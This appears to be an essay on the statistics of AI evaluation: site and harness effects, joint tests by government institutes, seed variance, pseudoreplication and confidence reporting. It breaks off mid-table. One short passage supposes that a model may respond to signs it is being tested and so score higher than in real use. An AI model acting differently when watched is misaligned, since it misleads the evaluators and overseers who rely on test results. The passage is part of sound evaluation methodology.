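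The best arrangement is for each site to run a small common set of problems as well as its own. Differences in scores on the common set come from the sites and from random variation between runs, so the evaluators can separate these effects from the effect of using different problems.

### How much harnesses and providers matter

Epoch AI compared several ways of running the same benchmarks. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions, it varied the prompt and temperature for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got average scores from 74% to 80%. The differences weren't statistically significant, and scores varied about as much when Epoch AI kept the set-up the same, so the range isn't good evidence of a site effect. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* repeats the range without this qualification.

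The scaffold, the part of the harness that gives an agent its tools and runs it step by step, had a much larger effect. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs, changing the scaffold moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. The standard error of a single score is only about 2 points, so sampling error can't easily explain gaps of that size.

Companies that host open models for paying users caused the widest gaps. Epoch AI ran GLM-4.6 on GPQA Diamond through 15 providers, averaging four runs at each. According to The Decoder, scores were around 80% at the best providers and below 40% at the worst. Some providers rejected requests that came too fast, some returned empty or truncated answers, and some enforced lower length limits than they advertised. In tests of gpt-oss, one service never received the setting for how long the model should reason,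 so its three reasoning levels performed alike.

Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and then counted them as wrong answers, which it normally doesn't do for the scores it publishes. Much of the gap between providers therefore reflects the reliability of their service rather than the model's capabilities. Those failures matter to a buyer who depends on a bad provider, but an evaluator making a claim about the model should fix them or exclude that provider. New models had more of these faults than established ones, which is a problem because readers most want independent results in the days after a release.

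Independent repeats often agree with developers' results. Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to those from its standardized runs. An older exception is the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond, while Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, with a margin of 3 points. Epoch AI suspected different settings but couldn't identify the cause, because evaluators often don't publish their prompt and temperature.

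### One model, two results on ARC-AGI-3

Two harnesses may give different scores because they test different things. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. The benchmark consists of small games whose rules the player has to discover. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations, using features that OpenAI designed.

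| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

An evaluator should treat the harness here as a fixed factor and report both results, 62.7% and 99.9%. Averaging them as if they came from two sites would give 81%, which describes neither set-up. The Standard harness is used to compare models from different companies under one minimal interface, while the Provider Adapter is used to measure what a model can do with its own company's memory features. Reasoning effort also changes the score by up to 45 points on one harness but by only about 3 on the other.

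Mixing up scores from different harnesses leads to false comparisons. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how Astra's 99.9% spread alongside the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, a score from the Standard harness. The outlet admits that its launch coverage made the same mistake. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, still a very large improvement. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already attributed much of the older model's low score to the harness, which neither retained reasoning nor condensed conversations.

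### Joint tests by government institutes

The closest thing to Many Labs for AI is a series of joint exercises by a network of government institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It adopted a name that stresses measurement instead of safety after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*.

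In the first exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the open model Llama-3.1 405B. Their experts met weekly and documented their settings. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, gives the results on GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer.

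| Institute | GSM8K | SQuAD2.0 | Set-up for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 | Step-by-step reasoning, detailed instructions |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 | Basic instructions |
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Basic instructions, four worked examples |

The GSM8K results initially differed by 6.5 points, although all three institutes gave the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. The teams then exchanged code, read the transcripts together, and traced the gap to how the software extracted answers and to limits on reasoning length. Singapore's score rose to 96.2. Rerunning Singapore's code alone could easily have left these causes undetected.

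If teams compare results first and then look for bugs mainly at the site with the odd result, they will miss bugs that happen to bring a site's result closer to the others, and the final agreement will look better than it should. The network published both Singapore's first score and the corrected one, so readers can see how much the sites agreed before the correction.

On SQuAD2.0, the differences were partly deliberate. The American team spent extra time improving its prompt, and its score was 9.4 points above the British one. The three scores have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, while the American and British institutes reported margins of 0.3 and 0.4 for their own results. A reader of either report alone could not have known how much the choice of prompt mattered. The average of the three scores isn't useful, however, because the sites chose different levels of elicitation and so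 were estimating different things.

### From repeated runs to shared work

The second exercise, from early 2025, tested the open models Mistral Large and Gemma 2 on unsafe requests in ten languages. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026) report in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* that the institutes translated over 6,000 prompts, Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, and each institute judged answers in one to three languages. Only the Japanese and Mandarin tests were run at a second site, when Japan and Australia repeated them with slightly different computing set-ups.

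The main disagreement in this exercise was between people and the AI grader. They differed on 18.9% of answers in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin and 8.3% in French. Because different people judged each language, the high Japanese rate could reflect either a weaker grader in Japanese or stricter Japanese judges. Having two institutes judge the same answers in one language would separate these explanations.

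Local judges also noticed problems that a central team would probably miss, such as an item measuring different things in different countries. The Canadian team judged Cantonese answers from the viewpoint of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help violate the copyright of *The Waste Land*, but T. S. Eliot's copyright had expired in Canada in 2016, so helping was legal there.

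The United Kingdom ran the exercise's cybersecurity tests, and the members agreed on the prompts beforehand. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) credits this arrangement with faster review and less work to reconcile results than in the first exercise. But when members agree on the prompts, they can't measure how much the result depends on the prompt.

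The third exercise tested AI agents. Singapore again ran the main tests, this time on fraud and leaks of private data in nine languages. Seah and colleagues found that the two AI graders disagreed with human judges on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the grader and the language. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* puts the averages at about 23% and 28%. Human judges also varied, with some insisting on a pass or fail for every answer and others quick to mark doubtful cases as impossible to judge.

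For the cybersecurity part, the British, Australian and European Union teams first ran a baseline of ten attempts per task at the same temperature and length limit. Each team then varied different settings. Without the baseline, a low score from the team that raised the temperature might be due to that team's computers instead of the temperature. A stronger design would have had two teams try each setting.

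Independent readers are useful even when nobody repeats the runs. For example, Seah and colleagues give inconsistent accounts, in their detailed results and their summary of key findings, of which of the two models performed worse at a higher temperature. Someone with the logs could resolve this in minutes.

The exercises have continued on a smaller scale. In June 2026, Singapore AISI and Korea AISI (2026) published a joint evaluation of whether agents expose private data during ordinary use, with no attacker. Overall, though, the network has moved from running the same test at several sites to dividing one test among several institutes. This makes good use of scarce language skills but provides little information about between-site variance.

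### What the official guidance requires

*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in July 2026, gives outside evaluators advice on automatically graded tests that others have built. It excludes agent evaluations, studies of how much AI helps people, the construction of new tests and the interpretation of results. It also has no procedure for repeating a test at several sites or pooling their scores, although the network's first exercise showed why such a procedure is necessary.

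Much of its advice would still help a second site. Evaluators should keep full logs and record the model version, the provider, the exact version of the code and every setting. They should also run a few items first, compare the results with the developer's published scores, and investigate large discrepancies. This comparison is a sensible way to catch a faulty provider, but it can make sites less independent. A team that keeps adjusting its harness until it matches the developer will tend to confirm the developer's score, including any error in it. The team should also publish the score it had before the adjustments.

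The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary code that developers can use to show that they comply with the EU's AI law. Appendix 3 of its safety and security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility, as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes. Internal validity means that the test supports its conclusion under the test's own conditions, and external validity means that the conclusion also holds in real use. If a developer demonstrates reproducibility only by having a colleague rerun its code, the result could still depend on a bug in that code. A repeat by an outside site with its own harness would be much stronger evidence.

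### Cost, secrecy and access

Five sites don't have to cost five times as much in model fees, because they can divide the problems among them. In the invented case, a single site running all five sets of problems would have had a sampling error of only 0.9 points, but its score would have had a standard error of √(6 + 0.8), or 2.6 points, as an estimate of the mean over all possible sites. Dividing the same problems among five sites lowers that standard error to 1.4 points with the same number of runs. The work of building harnesses, reading transcripts and resolving disagreements does multiply with more sites. Epoch AI describes matching known scores through outside providers as laborious and expensive, and to save money it used four runs per provider instead of the usual 8 to 32.

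Splitting isn't possible when the test is a small, fixed set. ARC Prize spent $26,098 on Astra's best Standard result, so five full repeats at the same price would cost about $130,000. For results like this, a reasonable compromise is one outside repeat on a random part of the test, chosen after the first result is public. It would catch a gross error in the harness but not a difference of a few points.

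Secret items make an evaluation harder to repeat, because each additional site could leak them. The network's exercises relied mostly on public benchmarks, which avoids this problem but increases the risk that models have trained on the answers. A second site could instead send its harness to the organisation that holds the items, which tests the software but not the items, or write its own items to the same specification. Writing new items keeps both sets secret, but one set may be harder, and that difference will look like a site effect unless both sites also run a small common set.

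Access to the model limits the sites' independence the most. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open model such as Llama, and the first two exercises tested only open models. When a developer keeps a model on its own servers, every site relies on the same service. A fault there, or an unannounced change to the model, affects all the sites at once, so comparing their results can't reveal it. Outside hosts aren't always an option. When the test items are private, choosing between the developer's service and an outside host is awkward even for open models. Epoch AI warns that developers' own services often give weaker guarantees of data security than outside ones.

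Sites can reduce this dependence but not remove it. They should request the same named snapshot (a fixed version of the model) and run a few identical items at the start and end of testing to detect changes. They should also report their level of access. If one site can see the model's hidden reasoning or switch off its refusals and another can't, the two are testing different systems. A developer that chooses which organisations get access, and on what terms, also influences which sites are in the sample. The random-effects interval for a new site assumes that the tested sites resemble those left out, and five partners chosen by the developer may not resemble them.

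## What one deployed model can and cannot show

When several sites test the same model, their results describe only that model, even if they agree perfectly. Readers often want to know something broader, such as whether the developer's training method works or what AI systems can do. The *unit of inference* is the kind of thing a conclusion is about, and it determines what counts as another observation.

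| Claim | Unit of inference | One more observation |
|---|---|---|
| This snapshot solves 84% of school mathematics problems. | One snapshot | Another problem |
| This product will solve about 84% of them over the next year. | One product over time | The product at a later date or after an update |
| This training method produces models that solve about 84%. | One training method | Another model trained the same way with a new seed |
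| AI systems solve about 84%. | AI systems in general | A model with different data and ancestry |

If a developer tests one snapshot and announces that its method "teaches models to reason," it is making a claim about a training method based on evidence about a single model.

### A million runs of one model

The score of model $m$ on run $k$ of item $i$ is the sum of five parts:

$$y_{mik} = \mu + a_m + b_i + c_{mi} + e_{mik}.$$

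Here $\mu$ is the mean over all models and items in the target population. The model effect $a_m$ is how much better model $m$ does than the average model, and the item effect $b_i$ is how easy item $i$ is for models in general. The interaction $c_{mi}$ is how well model $m$ suits item $i$ in particular, and $e_{mik}$ is the random variation in a single run.

If an evaluator tests only one model, every score contains the same model effect $a_1$. Averaging over items and runs estimates $\mu + a_1$, and no further data on that model can separate the two. If the model scores 84%, it could be 4 points better than an average model that scores 80%, or 24 points better than one that scores 60%. The evaluator also can't separate an item's effect from its interaction with the model, so a problem that the model fails may be hard for every model or only for this one.

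With $M$ independent models, $n$ items and $K$ runs of each combination, the variance of the estimate of $\mu$ is

$$\frac{\sigma_a^2}{M} + \frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_c^2}{Mn} + \frac{\sigma_e^2}{MnK}.$$

The next table uses invented variances of 25 for models, 600 for items, 244 for the interaction and 500 for runs, all in squared percentage points.

| Design | Total runs | Standard error for one model | Standard error for models in general |
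|---|---|---|---|
| 1 model, 200 problems, 1 run each | 200 | 2.6 points | 5.6 points |
| 1 model, 200 problems, 5,000 runs each | 1,000,000 | 2.1 points | 5.4 points |
| 10 models, 200 problems, 1 run each | 2,000 | 2.6 points | 2.4 points |

A million runs of one model barely improve the estimate for models in general, while 2,000 runs spread across ten models cut its error by more than half. In practice, an evaluator with one model is worse off than the table suggests, because data from one model can't be used to estimate $\sigma_a^2$, and the value of 25 has to come from another source.

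Biologists call the mistake of counting those runs as independent evidence *pseudoreplication*. Hurlbert (1984), in *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, defined it as testing for a treatment effect when the experimenter did not repeat the treatment or the repeats are not independent. Suppose a researcher gives a drug to one pregnant rat and a placebo to another, then weighs ten pups from each litter. The pups in a litter share their mother's genes and milk, so one litter may be heavier simply because its mother was healthier. Weighing every pup a hundred times would produce 2,000 measurements, but they would still come from only two mothers. In AI, the training method corresponds to the drug, the trained model to the mother and the model's answers to the measurements.

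The mistake is common even where regulators give clear guidance. *What exactly is 'N' in cell culture and animal experiments?* (Lazic, Clarke-Williams and Munafò, 2018) surveyed published experiments that treated parents and measured their offspring. Only 22% replicated the right unit, 46% contained pseudoreplication, and the rest gave too little information to judge.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) applies the term to studies that analyse a model's responses as if each came from a different person. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) adds that repeated replies to the same prompt in fresh conversations may be independent draws from a model's outputs, and so legitimate evidence about that model, but they all come from the same parameters and training history.

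Schank argues in *Is Pseudoreplication a Pseudoproblem?* that the worry about pseudoreplication rests on misunderstandings of randomization, independence and hypothesis testing. Hurlbert himself later pointed out that some experiments without repeated treatments can still be tested validly. But the arithmetic above doesn't depend on the label. The variation between models belongs in the error when a claim covers untested models, but not when it covers only the tested model.

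### Training the same model twice

Retraining with a new seed shows how much the model effect varies within one training method. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (Kirouane and Petrocheilos, 2026) fine-tuned a 36-billion-parameter Alibaba model to reason in Greek, and did this three times, changing only the seed. On the same 1,000 Greek items, the three resulting models scored 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4.

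Random variation between evaluation runs is unlikely to explain the gap. The models ran at temperature zero, and when the team regenerated a related model's answers to 5,156 items, every answer was identical. The gap was larger than any single-run difference the team had attributed to better data or training recipes, and they withdrew five conclusions they had already written down.

The score averages mathematics, commonsense and logic, and most of the gap came from logic, where the weak model scored 35.6 and the others scored 56.2 and 54.0. That difference accounts for nearly 7 of the 7.5 points between the first two seeds. The weak model also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41% of items, compared with 10% and 3% for the others. The seed therefore changed at least partly how the model answered, and a scoring rule less sensitive to format might have produced a smaller gap.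 All three models reasoned in Greek, and their typical reasoning length ranged only from 132 to 152 words. One seed may therefore be enough for claims about how a method affects reasoning language or length, but far too few for claims about how it affects scores.

Three seeds give a standard deviation of 4.4 points, but the 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from 2.3 to 27.7. The result comes from one configuration of one model family. Kirouane and Petrocheilos used LoRA, which trains small added matrices instead of all the model's weights. Their model was a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each word through only a few of its parts. A new seed may change which parts get trained, so a conventional model could be more stable, but they didn't test one. The study also doesn't show what would happen if someone repeated the original training from scratch.

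Other recent studies disagree about how much scores vary between training runs. In *ParetoRSI-Gym* (2026), AI coding agents tried to improve a 4-billion-parameter model. Standard deviations over three training seeds were mostly between 1 and 3 points, but reached 6.9 on coding tests. Two studies examined a short first phase of training on artificial languages. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) found unexpectedly high variance between identical set-ups, including in its smallest models, which had 154 million parameters. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) trained models with 3 billion parameters, and their average score without that phase ranged only from 54.0 to 54.5 over three seeds. Individual tests can be less stable than the average: on one grammar test, the scores spread over 1.6 points and the effect of the extra phase changed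 sign.

### Equal scores, different models

Seeds can also matter when models score the same. A training process is *underspecified* if it can return many models that do equally well on data like the training data but behave differently elsewhere (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020, *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*). The training objective doesn't determine which of these models training returns, so the result depends on arbitrary details such as the seed.

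Researchers trained an image-recognition model 50 times. Accuracy on the standard ImageNet test averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The models' ranking on the standard test was a poor guide to their ranking on the corrupted images.

They saw something similar in BERT, an early language model from Google. They trained it from scratch five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times, which produced 100 models. Accuracy at working out whom a pronoun refers to ranged only from 96.0% to 96.5%, so a buyer who looked only at accuracy would have considered the models interchangeable. But the correlation between the models' gender associations for occupations and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.26 to 0.51.

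In *The MultiBERTs*, Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021) released 25 separately trained copies of BERT so that researchers could base conclusions about a training procedure on more than one model. The original BERT's scores mostly fell within the range of the copies' scores, but it beat all of them on one test and did worse on another. Small differences in the training set-up may explain part of these exceptions.

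*PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) is the largest such collection for models that generate text, with ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Accuracy was mostly consistent across seeds, with two outliers among the 50 runs. But models of the same size reached similar averages by solving partly different sets of questions. Their agreement on individual questions was only moderate, at about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

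Both outliers were at the largest size, and both had sudden spikes in their training error. Together with the one weak model out of three in the Greek study, this suggests that training variation may come more from occasional bad runs than from small differences among all runs. In that case, three seeds are a poor safeguard, because if one run in five goes wrong, three seeds will miss the problem about half the time. A developer would probably notice such a spike and restart, so a released model is one that somebody chose to keep, not a random draw from its training method.

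Fixing the seed doesn't remove the problem, because rounding on the hardware can also change the course of training. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, changed one weight of a small network by the smallest amount the computer could represent. Over many repeats, such changes produced nearly as much variation as all the other sources of randomness combined.

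Training a frontier model costs so much that developers rarely do it twice. Each of the MultiBERTs, which are tiny by current standards, took four and a half days to train on 16 specialised chips. *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks* (2024) used 256 high-end graphics processors for each of ten runs of a 7-billion-parameter model. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because they couldn't afford more. A company with the money for a second run of its largest model would usually rather spend it on a better model. As a result, nobody outside the developers has a good estimate of seed variation in frontier models, and extrapolating from small models is risky. For example, D'Amour and colleagues found that a larger image model trained on much more data varied less on pixelated images but more on images with altered contrast.

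### Related models and the shape of "general ability"

Testing several companies' models helps less than their number suggests, because the models are related. As *Theoretical and Methodological Framework for Studying Texts Produced by Large Language Models* (2024) points out, some models derive from older ones on purpose, and others learn from older models' text because developers can't easily filter it out of web data. If the effects of any two models have a correlation of $\rho$, then $M$ models provide as much information about the average model as

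$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With $\rho = 0.5$, 15 models count as about 1.9, and no number of models can count as more than 2.

Agreement between related models is easy to over-interpret. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) studied bias in how four language models treat the world's writing systems, and found correlations between 0.85 and 0.98 for every pair. It concludes that the bias isn't an artifact of one model's training pipeline. That is fair, but four models trained on much the same web text may agree because of that shared source, so their results may not be independent evidence.

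The usual significance tests are also unreliable when there are few models. *GYROval* (2026) puts the minimum for reliable clustered standard errors at about 50 clusters. It warns that when models are the clusters, tests on panels of 11 to 20 models produce false positives 8% to 12% of the time instead of 5%. A comparison of six "open" models with six "closed" models has only 12 clusters, well below that minimum, however many questions each model answers.

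The choice of models even affects what "general ability" appears to be. *Factor analysis* is a method that looks for a few underlying abilities to explain which test scores rise and fall together across models. Here are invented scores for six models on two tests:

| Model | Arithmetic | Translation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 |
| B | 40 | 40 |
| C | 60 | 50 |
| D | 80 | 80 |
| E (a calculation specialist) | 80 | 20 |
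| F (a translation specialist) | 20 | 80 |

Among models A to D, the two scores have a correlation of 0.96, so an analyst would report a single general ability. Adding models E and F lowers the correlation to about −0.06, and the same analyst would report two unrelated abilities, although no model or test has changed. An ability can also be missing from the results because the models don't differ in it. If every model in the sample scores 99% on arithmetic, arithmetic doesn't explain any differences between them, however much they rely on it.

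The ADeLe Team blames this dependence, along with narrow sets of benchmarks, for the disagreement over how many factors there are. Ilic found one, Epoch AI two, and Burnell and colleagues three. Human abilities have a stable structure, so psychologists can reuse their factors for decades, but the population of AI models changes every few months. The team's own study has a related weakness because its 15 models come from only three families. The invented scores show that the point about changing populations is still sound.

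An evaluator cannot calculate correlations across models from a single model. *Cognitive phantoms in LLMs through the lens of latent variables* (2024) observes that nobody can validate a psychological test on a single individual, and that it is unclear whether a language model resembles an individual or a population. An evaluator can describe one model's strengths and weaknesses in detail, but needs other models to show that a test measures a general ability that distinguishes better models from worse ones.

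### When one snapshot is enough

A regulator deciding whether a company may release a snapshot could reasonably reply that variation between training seeds doesn't matter. The company will serve exact copies of one set of weights, so no user will ever receive the model that another seed would have produced. The regulator needs to know $\mu + a_1$, which a test of this model estimates, and has no reason to separate the two terms. Requiring evidence about a wider population of models would delay the decision and add uncertainty from models that nobody plans to release. The right way to improve the evidence is to test this snapshot on more tasks, in more realistic conditions.

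This reply is correct for claims about the snapshot. An example from Kirouane and Petrocheilos shows how the conclusion depends on the unit. After releasing one of their Greek models, they trained it further with rewards for correct and properly formatted answers, and its accuracy on 5,156 items rose from 73.7% to 77.0%. They don't count this as a gain because it is smaller than the 7.7-point range between seeds. They are right to be cautious about claiming that the extra training improves accuracy, but a user choosing between the two released versions can ignore the seeds. By the simple formula, the standard error of the difference is less than 1 point, so the newer version is very likely better on items of this kind.

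If one model completes a task, that proves an AI system can do it, but one model's failure is much weaker evidence that none can, since another model might succeed.

### What can change after the test

The regulator's reply depends on the weights, settings and use staying close to those in the test. A product name usually covers a series of snapshots, and every update brings a new model effect. An update can also change some behaviours much more than others, so an evaluator who rechecks only one can miss a larger change in another. In the Greek example, the extra training raised accuracy by 3.3 points and cut the share of answers in the wrong format from 24.1% to 2.8%.

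Changing a model's settings can affect its score more than updating the model. Before any fine-tuning, the same Alibaba model scored 20.8 on the Greek items when it had to stop after 1,536 tokens (word fragments), and 77.2 with a limit of 4,096. At the lower limit, two-thirds of its attempts never reached a final answer. A company that lowers the limit to save money may therefore invalidate the evaluation without changing the snapshot. New tools can also raise performance without changing the snapshot, which is a concern if the release decision relied on the model's inability to do something dangerous.

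New users bring tasks that the test didn't sample. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten copies of a system that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random starting point. Accuracy varied more between copies on photographs from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the small number of such photographs could not easily explain the difference. A clinic using that camera would have had to test its copy on its own photographs to learn whether it was one of the better ones, because the standard results couldn't have shown this.

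A model may also behave differently in a test than in use. Test questions are often tidier than real requests, and a model might respond to signs that it is being tested. If this raises every test score by the same amount, the increase becomes part of $\mu + a_1$, and more runs won't remove it. Evaluators can check for this by scoring a random sample of real requests, with the users' permission, alongside test items written to look like them. They would need to investigate any gap, since the real requests might just be harder.

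### Designs that add the missing observations

Testing the last few checkpoints from a training run takes little compute and shows whether a score depends on exactly when training stopped. It can't replace retraining, because all the checkpoints share one starting point and one data order. If the run went wrong early, every later checkpoint may be affected.

A team that wants to make a claim about a training method can test it by training several small models with different random seeds. *ReScraper* (2026), which presents a way of cleaning web text for training, trained 400-million-parameter models on its own data and on a rival's, using five seeds for each. The worst model trained on its data scored higher than the best trained on the rival's. This is good evidence that the method helps at that size, but the variation between seeds at larger sizes remains unmeasured.

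Comparing models seed by seed saves a lot of runs. In the 3-billion-parameter study of artificial languages, the gain in average score was 1.9, 1.9 and 1.7 points when each pair of models shared a seed. Without such pairing, Kirouane and Petrocheilos calculate that they would have needed about 11 seeds per recipe to detect a difference of 6.3 points with 90% power, and about 40 to detect 3.2 points. Sellam and colleagues provide a way to include both seeds and items in the error, the *Multi-Bootstrap*:

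1. Draw a new set of seeds at random from the tested ones, allowing repeats.
2. Draw a new set of test items in the same way.
3. Calculate the average score, or the paired difference, for those seeds and items.
4. Repeat this thousands of times and use the spread of the results as the uncertainty.

With only three or five seeds, this will probably understate the uncertainty, since resampling a few values can't reveal a rare bad run.

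To support a claim about AI systems in general, an evaluator should test models with different developers, training data and ancestry, and report the number of families as well as the number of models. The evaluator can then leave out one family at a time and predict its scores from the others. If the errors are large, the conclusion shouldn't be extended to a new family. Even small errors are only weak evidence about a future model built in a different way.

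**Re-testing after release.** A claim about how a product performs over time requires testing it on a schedule and after every announced update or change of settings. Suppose the evaluator keeps 400 secret problems and compares each new version with the original release. If the two versions' results differ on 10% of the problems, the standard error of the difference is 1.6 points, and the test can detect a change of about 4.4 points with 80% power. If the developer still offers the old snapshot, the evaluator can run it again on the same day to distinguish a change in the model from a change in the harness.

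Frequent testing is another case of many comparisons. With independent weekly tests at the 5% level, an unchanged product has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year. The evaluator can check each alarm on a second set of problems before announcing a change. Some of the problems should also come from recent use, because a fixed set will gradually stop representing what people ask the product to do.

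## Reporting degrees of confidence instead of pass or fail

Buyers and regulators often want a yes-or-no answer. Suppose an education ministry will approve a model for homework help only if it can solve at least 80% of the problems in the country's mathematics textbooks. The ministry draws 200 of those problems at random and passes any model that solves at least 160. A model that can solve 77% of all the textbook problems will pass by luck about 18% of the time, and one that can solve 83% will fail about 11% of the time.

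These error rates come from the binomial distribution, which gives the chance of each possible number of successes in independent attempts. For a model with true rate $\theta$,

$$P(\text{pass}) = \sum_{k=160}^{200}\binom{200}{k}\theta^k(1-\theta)^{200-k}.$$

The ministry could raise the pass mark or lengthen the test.

| True rate | Chance of solving 160 of 200 | Chance of solving 170 of 200 | Chance of solving 800 of 1,000 |
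|---|---|---|---|
| 77% | 18% | under 1% | about 1% |
| 83% | 89% | 26% | over 99% |

A stricter pass mark nearly eliminates wrong passes but fails three-quarters of the models that are good enough. A longer test reduces both errors, but even a very long one helps little with a model whose true rate is almost exactly 80%, which will pass about half the time.

### From error rates to a probability

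The table starts from a model's true rate, but the ministry knows the score and wants to estimate the true rate from it. That estimate depends partly on which models developers submit. If half of them have a true rate of 77% and half have 83%, about 17% of the models that pass the 200-problem test will be below the standard. If four in five have a true rate of 77% and the rest have 83%, about 45% of those that pass the same test will be below it.

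For a model that solves 168 of the 200 problems, a flat prior gives a Beta(169, 33) distribution for the true rate, and the probability that the rate exceeds 80% is

$$P(\theta > 0.8) = \int_{0.8}^{1} \text{Beta}(\theta;\,169,\,33)\,d\theta \approx 0.92.$$

Reporting only a pass or fail leaves out most of this information. A model that solves 160 problems passes, but the probability that it meets the standard is only 47%. A model that solves 159 problems fails, although its probability is 40%, only 7 percentage points lower. The 47% is just under half because a flat prior pulls the estimate of the model's success rate slightly towards 50%.

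The 92% also depends on assumptions. The next table varies the prior and then adds the sources of error that the simple calculation leaves out. For these errors it uses the invented standard deviations from earlier sections, 3 points between wordings of the instructions and 2.4 points between sites.

| Assumptions | Probability that the true rate exceeds 80% |
|---|---|
| Flat prior, sampling error only | 92% |
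| Prior worth 100 earlier problems, with 75% solved | 68% |
| Prior worth 100 earlier problems, with 88% solved | 99% |
| Flat prior, plus variation between wordings | 82% |
| The same, plus variation between sites | 78% |
| The same, if contamination had raised the score by 2 points | 64% |

The true rate is an average over reasonable wordings in the last three rows, and also over sites in the last two. A pass mark ignores wording, sites and contamination, though someone who distrusts priors may prefer it. An evaluator can publish the probability under two or three priors, list the error sources included, and let readers choose the row that matches their beliefs.

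### How likely a claim is, and how good the evidence is

Suppose two evaluators each say that a model has a 50% chance of solving the next problem of a new kind. Both started from a flat prior, but the first has seen the model solve 49 of 98 such problems and the second has seen no results. If the model then solves three problems in a row, the first evaluator's estimate rises to 51% and the second's to 80%. Although both estimates were initially 50%, a reader could rely only on the first to stay roughly the same.

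The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research for governments, therefore reports two things separately. Its *likelihood* scale assigns a probability range to each of several fixed phrases.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
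| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Its *confidence* scale has five levels, from very low to very high. Authors choose a level based on how robust the evidence is and how well the lines of evidence agree. Confidence is separate from probability, so a claim can be "likely" with either high or low confidence.

On this scale, the claim that "the model solves more than 80% of textbook problems" is very likely if the evaluator counts only sampling error, likely if the evaluator also counts variation across wordings and sites, and about as likely as not if contamination also raised the score by 2 points.

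Readers often misunderstand phrases like "very likely". In 1951, an American intelligence report called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, then deputy head of the office that produced it, later asked the colleagues who had agreed on those words what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from about 20% to 80%. Budescu and colleagues (2014) gave sentences from IPCC reports to members of the public in 24 countries. People interpreted both "very likely" and "very unlikely" as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought their interpretations closer to the official meaning. An evaluator should therefore always give the number, and can drop the phrase if space is short.

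### Rating the evidence for a general ability

Medicine has a more detailed procedure for judging the quality of evidence, called GRADE. Reviewers rate their certainty in a finding as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomized trials starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe patients starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons:

- *risk of bias*, such as patients who knew which treatment they were getting
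- *inconsistency*, when studies disagree and nobody can explain why
- *indirectness*, when the patients, treatments or outcomes differ from the ones in question
- *imprecision*, when the interval is too wide to settle the matter
- *publication bias*, when unfavourable studies have probably stayed in a drawer

They can also raise the rating, mainly for observational studies, if the effect is very large, if it grows with the dose, or if the likely biases would have hidden the effect instead of creating it.

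This approach needs little change to work for AI. An evaluation with a random sample of tasks and a plan fixed in advance could start at a high rating, as a randomized trial does, while a convenience benchmark would start at low. In an invented example, two sites examined the claim that a model reasons better than the average university graduate by testing the model and 150 graduates on 1,200 randomly drawn tasks.

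| Reason to lower the rating | Invented evidence | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Scores on freshly written tasks match the others. | None |
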